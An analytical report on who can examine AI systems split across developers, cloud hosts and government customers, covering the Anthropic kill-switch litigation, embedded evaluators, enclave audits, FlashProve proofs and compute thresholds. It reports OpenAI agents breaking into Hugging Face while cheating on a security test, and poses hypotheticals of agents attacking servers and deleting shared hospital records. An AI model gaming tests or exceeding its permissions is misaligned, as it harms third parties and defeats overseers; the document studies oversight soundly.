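Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) replied that it must decide for itself what its AI tools could safely do. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, according to Lawfare.

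The lawsuits produced an unusually clear public description of who controls a model after delivery. The government argued that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, as reported in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). An Anthropic executive named Ramasamy denied this in a court filing. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) gives his main points:

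- Anthropic has no back door and no remote "kill switch".
- Its staff can't log in to the department's systems to change or disable a model during an operation.
- It can deliver an update only if the government and the government's cloud provider, which AI News identifies as AWS, both approve.
- It can't see the prompts or other data that military users enter.

Anthropic repeated in April that it has no access once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). It also told the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them (Axios, 2026).

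The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found in August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" the kind of access at issue. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't readily interpret. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. The judge held that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on such criticism.

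Here separation helped to clear Anthropic. If a Claude model on a classified network suddenly changed, an examiner would start with the government and AWS, since nothing could reach the network without their approval. The ruling is limited proof, though, because "undisputedly" describes a fact that the two sides no longer contested, and a judge can accept such a fact without anyone inspecting the network. A lack of remote access also can't clear Anthropic of anything it trained into the model before delivery, so the department has to rely on its tests for that.

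The same barrier applies if the customer is the suspect. Suppose an official promised not to use Claude for mass surveillance and then used it to search millions of Americans' messages. Anthropic would have no record of the prompts, so even with the promise in writing, it might never learn that the official had broken it. AWS might see a rise in computing load. The department could have a complete log of every search, but it would also be the suspect. An examiner would need both security clearance and legal power over the department, which a court or a congressional committee might have and Anthropic doesn't.

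### An attack that crossed company lines

An incident that starts at one company can harm another. Suppose a developer is testing several hundred AI agents on machines rented from a cloud host, and some of the agents break into a software company's servers. The software company has records of what happened on its servers, and the developer has the agents' messages and reasoning. The host has only records of which machines were busy and where their traffic went.

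An outside evaluator with no legal powers offers to investigate. The evaluator could use the software company's records to list which files the agents opened and when. But the evaluator couldn't determine from those records how many agents discussed the attack without joining it, or what the agents were trying to achieve.

For that, the evaluator would need material from the developer, whose agents were responsible. It could check that material against the software company's records, but only for acts that reached the company's servers. The host's traffic records might reveal connections to other victims that the developer had left out. The evaluator couldn't fine anyone or order a company to open its files. It could publish its findings, and Bovens would count bad publicity as a consequence, but a company can refuse to admit an investigator who has no other power.

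### Records that a court could reach

A court can order an AI developer to hand over its logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, and offered to search the conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. A district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

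The publishers could get the conversations because OpenAI had them. American procedural rules cover documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", so a developer can't escape such an order by storing its logs on rented servers. But a court can't order a company to produce a conversation that nobody kept. If the conversations had taken place on Amazon Bedrock, where developers never see the prompts, the same order to a developer would have produced nothing, and the publishers would have had to approach customers who had switched on their own logging.

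This case comes closest to meeting every premise. The developer controlled the records, which covered what the model had written, and the court could read them and enforce its judgement. The case also shows that the arrangement can reduce the privacy of users who had no part in the dispute, because removing names from a conversation doesn't remove everything a user has written about an illness or a divorce.

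### Many hands

Separation may make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each party can blame another. Bovens traces this difficulty, the problem of many hands, to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Bovens adds that officials often leave before anyone notices that their ideas have failed.

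Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and inadequate testing all played a part, and different people were responsible for each. She named three further obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

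A partitioned cloud involves more parties and gives each a better excuse when something goes wrong. For example, an employee of a freight company might tell an AI agent, which the company uses through a host's platform, to free up some storage. The agent deletes delivery records that the company shares with a hospital, and the hospital runs out of a drug. The freight company may truthfully say that it wanted only to tidy its own files, the developer that it couldn't see the instruction or stop the agent, and the host that it supplied the machines and had promised not to read its customers' data.

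People usually excuse someone who couldn't have known about a harm, and a strong partition gives a company proof that it couldn't have known. A company could choose a design for that reason, advertising its inability to see across the partition as privacy for customers while planning to cite it as a defence if harm occurs.

Bovens describes four ways for an examiner to deal with many hands inside a public organisation. Most of them work badly between two companies.

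| Approach | Inside one organisation | Between a developer and its host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate | Hold the organisation responsible as a single body | The examiner still has to decide which company to hold responsible |
| Hierarchical | Hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below | Nobody is above both companies |
| Collective | Hold any member responsible for the whole | A law can make each company liable for the full loss, even if it contributed little |
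| Individual | Judge each person by their own contribution | The examiner has to find out who did what on both sides |

If one company had trained the model, owned the data centre and run the agent, the hospital could have held that company responsible without finding out which department had made the mistake. When these roles are split between companies, the hospital has to establish which company was at fault.

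### How separate records can assign blame

The best reply to the objection is that an examiner can't judge people by their own contributions, which Bovens considers the fairest approach, without knowing what each person contributed. If the developer, the host and the freight company had all used one set of administrator accounts and one log that any of them could edit, just as many people would have been involved, but an examiner would have had no reliable way to tell who did what.

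With separate records, the hospital's examiner could begin to assign blame. The freight company's log contains the employee's exact instruction, to delete everything older than 30 days. The developer's record identifies the model version, so the examiner can test that version with the same instruction. The host's log shows that a freight company administrator went against the platform's advice and gave the agent permission to delete the hospital's shared records. Most of the blame then falls on the freight company. If tests showed that the model often deleted records despite a warning that they were shared, the developer would deserve some blame too.

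A company can also be held accountable for arranging not to know. An examiner may accept that a host couldn't read a tenant's files and still ask why it sold such a powerful service with no way to learn about misuse. Since the Azure inquiry, Microsoft has moved toward learning about misuse in other ways. It promises to review national security work more closely before signing a contract, when it can ask a customer about its purposes without opening any files. It has also given employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. Such a channel might have brought the audio files to headquarters' attention.

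The law can give companies a reason of their own to keep good records. Suppose the hospital loses $10 million and can recover all of it from any of the three companies, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. If it sues the host, and the host's records prove that it contributed only 5% of the fault, the host can claim

$10 million × 0.95 = $9.5 million

from the others, assuming they can pay. Without records it may have to bear the whole loss. Companies facing that rule would want thorough logs for their own defence. Nissenbaum made a related recommendation, strict liability for defective software sold to consumers. The rule has a drawback on a shared site, because a host that may have to pay for its tenants' mistakes will want to see more of what they do, and a developer with a rival host has good reason to refuse.

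The reply is stronger than the objection only if one examiner can read every company's records. Otherwise, a company whose records are closed to the examiner can give an excuse that nobody can check. If the freight company had never switched on logging, there would be no record of its exact instruction, and nobody could tell whether the agent had obeyed an unwise order or misunderstood a sensible one. If the host could keep its permission log secret, the hospital couldn't prove that the freight company had given the agent access to the records.

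### Two clouds

Two hypothetical clouds have opposite faults. In the sealed cloud, no party can read, change or disrupt what belongs to another, and every act leaves a record that nobody can erase, but no court, regulator or auditor may see those records. In the leaky cloud, the host's staff sometimes read tenants' data and the logs have gaps, but an examiner can enter any data hall, copy any log, question any employee under oath and fine any company.

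In each cloud, a developer learns that criminals are using its model to defraud pensioners. Fixing the problem would cost $40 million. In the sealed cloud, the developer's log contains every warning it received and the name of the manager who ignored them. Since no outsider will ever read it, ignoring the warnings costs the developer nothing. In the leaky cloud, suppose that because of the gaps the examiner can prove only one such case in four, and that the fine is $200 million. The expected fine is

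0.25 × $200 million = $50 million,

so the developer does better to fix the problem. That would remain true until the examiner's success rate fell below 20%. The pensioners are safer with patchy records and a strong examiner than with perfect records that nobody may read.

The result reverses for theft of weights, which the sealed cloud would prevent. If a technician in the leaky cloud copies a model and sells it abroad, the examiner can send him to prison but can't recall the copy. A developer might therefore prefer the sealed cloud, while the people its model could harm would often prefer the leaky one.

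The kind of leak also matters. Staff who only read a tenant's data do harm, but they leave the examiner's evidence intact. If staff can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, they could make an innocent company look guilty, and a powerful examiner would then punish it. The pensioners should therefore prefer the leaky cloud only if its logs have gaps but no forged entries.

The sealed cloud would also be easier to repair. A legislature could pass a law giving it an examiner, who could read years of complete records from the first day. Better equipment would improve the leaky cloud's future logs, but it couldn't restore entries that were never written.

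## How an outside examiner can check a partitioned system

Adding an outside examiner to the sealed cloud would also weaken its partitions, because anyone who can read a developer's records might pass its secrets to a competitor. The table compares four ways to limit that risk.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Whom one has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators work inside the developer | How the developer trains, tests and supervises its models | Much confidential information, but only to the evaluators | The evaluators, and the developer to show them what matters |
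| Tests in a trusted execution environment | That an agreed test ran on a particular model and gave these results | The results | The chip's maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof (mathematical evidence that a claim is true, which reveals nothing else) | That a particular model produced a particular answer | Nothing about the weights | Whoever designed the proof and wrote the software that checks it |
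| Records kept by the host | How much computing a tenant used and when | Usage figures | The host |

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. These "embedded" evaluators work in the developer's offices and on its computers, but another organisation employs them.

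Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, says the problem arose long before the model reached the version outsiders would have tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but a test of a finished model can't show how well a developer supervises its unfinished ones.

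The developers worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources, describes two precautions under discussion. A developer's employees could watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could be barred from working at two developers at once. The second resembles Brewer and Nash's rule for analysts but is weaker, because it would end with the evaluator's assignment.

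The same report says that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what it removed.

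Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR also keeps its embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the team because evaluators may also work for other companies.

METR also has no access to customers' data, so it can study how Anthropic looks for misuse but can't read the conversation in which a particular customer misused Claude. Access to Anthropic's systems doesn't include a host's maintenance logs either. If METR suspected that a technician at SpaceX had tampered with a server, it would also need SpaceX's cooperation.

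Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its evaluators and decide what they may read.

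### What METR could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

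That reason is plausible, since a technique that speeds up AI research matters both to a competitor and to someone assessing the danger. But readers have to take METR's word that the evidence supports the conclusion. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

A second report gives some reassurance that METR can disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who had only the public version of the risk report would have had much less basis for saying so.

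Examiners also need enough time to use their access, because a developer could hand over every log without anyone reading most of them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

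Evaluators' financial ties to the developer raise another doubt. In September, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to avoid upsetting a partner.

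### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the news reports show that the assessors' terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
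| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks from early December checking OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | OpenAI approves the staff and their access; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

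Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, unlike the public, can compare the evidence with the conclusions.

Apollo Research will test specific safety claims, as it had recommended in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), including the claim that OpenAI's models haven't tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

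That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens interviews as evidence, because employees are most useful to an examiner when they know something the records don't show. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

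Employees may also hesitate to talk to an outside examiner. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right.

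Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. I think that is fair, because examining unreleased models and training records improves on testing finished products, but OpenAI still controls too much of what each assessor sees for the access to resemble an employee's.

### Tests inside a trusted execution environment

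An examiner can also test a model without joining the developer's staff. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety tests in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to Bicakci's summary, attestation lets outsiders verify that a specific test was run on a specific model and that nobody altered the results. They don't have to trust the auditor's staff or equipment. The prototype ran typical audit tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta publishes, so the demonstration didn't put any company's secret weights at risk.

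The developer brings encrypted weights, and the examiner brings test questions and a program to run the test. Both sides agree on the program first. The enclave then attests that it is running that program, receives the keys, runs the test and releases only the results. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them.

The results also need limits, because a program that exported enough of the model's internal calculations could help someone reconstruct its weights. Pour Demain, a policy group in Brussels, has designed a version that restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. Examiners can record some internal calculations, or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, without taking the weights away.

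Pour Demain tried this with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. Its largest test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made these examinations 33% to 38% slower. Enclaves typically slow ordinary use of a model by 5% to 7%.

They trace the difference to how the main processor instructs the accelerator. The processor normally records a long sequence of instructions once and replays it for each new token. To copy the model's internal calculations, the examiners' software has to turn this shortcut off and send the instructions one at a time. The enclave encrypts each exchange between the processor and the accelerator, so the extra exchanges add delay.

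Most of the delay comes from turning off the shortcut, which an examiner would have to do even without an enclave. In one comparison, examining the internal calculations on unprotected hardware raised the running time from 0.445 seconds to 1.567 seconds, and the enclave added another 0.6 seconds. Pour Demain measured the 33% to 38% slowdown on Tinfoil's platform. Tinfoil reports the result and has a commercial interest in a low figure. But even if the true slowdown were twice as large, a developer could accept it for an occasional audit.

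Attested tests have a different weakness. The model in the enclave may not be the one customers use. The examiner can check this by also collecting attestations from the machines that serve customers and confirming that both sets contain the same fingerprint of the weights. Even then, the test covers only the model, not whether anyone at the developer responds to warnings.

The physical attacks that let a host forge attestations also threaten these tests. The attacks are easier to avoid in an audit than in everyday service, because an audit may need only one or two servers. The developer and the examiner could put those in a guarded room that no rival operates.

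### Proofs that reveal nothing about the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trusted hardware. In April 2026 Bicakci judged that they required far too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the computation needed for a proof depends mostly on that smaller number.

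FlashProve works in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. Making it takes about 39 minutes and serves for roughly 16 million requests.
2. After answering a request, the developer calculates a proof that the committed model produced the answer.
3. The customer or examiner checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor.

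Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 accelerator can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making proofs used 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as processing the same text with ordinary software.

At that price no developer would prove every answer, but an examiner could check a sample. Suppose a developer promises to use an approved model and secretly substitutes a cheaper one for 1% of requests. The examiner picks 300 past requests at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that the sample misses every substitution is

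0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05,

so the examiner has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. If each request is 1,024 tokens long, one H100 can make the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes, and the examiner can check them in 85 minutes. The developer must not know in advance which requests the examiner will choose. It must also have committed to its full log, for example with a Merkle tree, or it could leave the substituted answers out.

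A developer could use the same method to check a host. If the host altered the weights on a rented server, the answers would no longer match the commitment. The proof wouldn't stop the host from copying the weights, though, because the machine that makes the proof needs them in readable form.

FlashProve is still some way from everyday use. Each request is limited to 1,024 tokens, and many customers' documents are longer. It also needs a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary software with the words the whole-number model ranked highest. None matched at every position, although nobody had swapped the model. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number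 version, or the examiner would have to accept a looser check, which would also make cheating easier.

The proofs also depend on correct software. The team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to show that a false proof can't pass. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the checked mathematics and the working code match. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve with Claude.

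Secret models may present another obstacle. Checking a calculation generally requires knowing what kind of calculation it is, so an examiner would probably need to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists possible uses for regulators, such as confirming that a company serves only approved models. That would help an examiner who suspects the company has substituted another model. If the approved model gave dangerous advice, the proof would show which model gave it, but not who asked for it or why.

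### The host as record keeper

A host already meters its tenants' use of its machines, so an examiner could get some facts without asking the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving hosts four roles in regulation:

- **Securer.** The host protects models and data from theft.
- **Record keeper.** It keeps general records of use, such as how much computing each customer consumed.
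- **Verifier.** It checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they have reported.
- **Enforcer.** It restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Governments already use other businesses to monitor their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks keep records of payments that might be criminal. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud host can probably use technical and billing data to tell whether a large job is training a model or serving customers, and how much computing it consumed. But without the customer's code and data, the host can't verify what text the developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test.

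One privacy objection is that a duty to watch customers could grow until hosts were inspecting their files, and a hospital or newspaper might lose confidence in the cloud. Heim and colleagues would limit the records to general, non-confidential information and concentrate on the few customers who run the largest AI jobs. That would protect nearly everyone else but would help a large developer less, because metering figures can reveal its plans to a rival even when they contain no prompts.

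The host's own interests are a bigger problem. SpaceX, for example, would keep official records about Anthropic while building Grok, a competitor to Claude. It could cite the law to demand more information about Anthropic when acting as a verifier, and could gain customers and chips by shutting Claude down when acting as an enforcer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect a limited effect, since the rules would cover only the largest hosts and customers. That is less reassuring when those hosts are also the developer's main competitors.

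The record-keeping role is the easiest to make safe. The law could require a host to preserve the figures it already collects for billing and send them to a regulator, with a copy to the developer. The host would learn nothing new, and the developer could dispute errors. The regulator, not the host, would ask the developer for any other information it needed.

A rival host would also have to report its own training runs. Heim and colleagues say that a company shouldn't escape the rules by labelling its own work as internal use. No outside customer is billed for that work, so a regulator would have no bills to check the report against, but it could compare the report with the electricity supplier's readings.

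A developer can also split its work among several hosts, so that no single host's records show all of it.

### A training run close to the legal threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each accelerator achieves an effective 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The total is

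10,000 × 2,592,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is about 4% over the threshold. The examiner has to get the inputs from different places.

| Input | Who can supply it |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 accelerators | The host's meter |
| 30 days | The host's meter |
| The chips' top speed, say 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | The chip's maker |
| The 40% of that speed that the run achieved | The developer; the host can only estimate it |
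| Whether the chips were training one model throughout | The developer; the host can make a good guess |
| Earlier or later training of the same model elsewhere | The developer |

The result depends on the developer's figure of 40%. At 38%, the run would have taken 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and stayed under the threshold. No host could estimate the share so precisely from outside, so an examiner can't settle a case this close from the host's records alone.

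The host's figures can settle clearer cases. If the developer had rented only 3,000 of these accelerators for the month, it couldn't have reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations even at the chips' top speed, so the figures would be enough to prove that this run alone didn't cross the threshold.

The examiner can also test the developer's figures against the host's. For a typical language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. If the developer's logs show 200 billion weights and 8.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is

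6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup>,

which agrees well with the hardware figures. Suppose the developer instead reported only 4 trillion tokens, which would put the run at less than half the threshold. The accelerators would then have achieved under 19% of their top speed for a month. There might be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or idle chips, but the examiner would know what to ask about.

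### What the law requires

The main AI laws place their duties on developers. Legislators have amended some of these rules, so anyone relying on a date or threshold should check the current text.

| Rule | Status | Whom it reaches | Main duties to disclose or admit examiners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers | Notify the European Commission of a model over the threshold, assess its risks, report serious incidents |
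| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign | Use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
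| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | AI companies that signed | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator |

The AI Act makes the European Commission the strongest examiner by giving it powers that OpenAI's assessors don't have. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

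The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its machines can meet that duty only with the host's help, so the duty applies to the host indirectly, through their contract.

The California and New York laws both set their training compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the training run in the example would fall well short of that. SB 53, the California law, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help an examiner reach people the company hasn't chosen for interviews.

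OpenAI presents its four assessors as partly a response to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A voluntary pledge can lead a developer to let evaluators in, as it did here, but it doesn't give the evaluators a right to stay or to see a particular log.

None of these rules requires a host to keep records of its tenants' training for an examiner. Google and SpaceX have duties for the models they build, but those duties don't extend to Claude merely because it runs on their machines. A 2023 US executive order called for hosts to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

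A lawsuit can force both the developer and its cloud host to hand over records. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a case like this, American courts can demand records from the host even if it isn't being sued. But the host may already have deleted them in the ordinary course of business.
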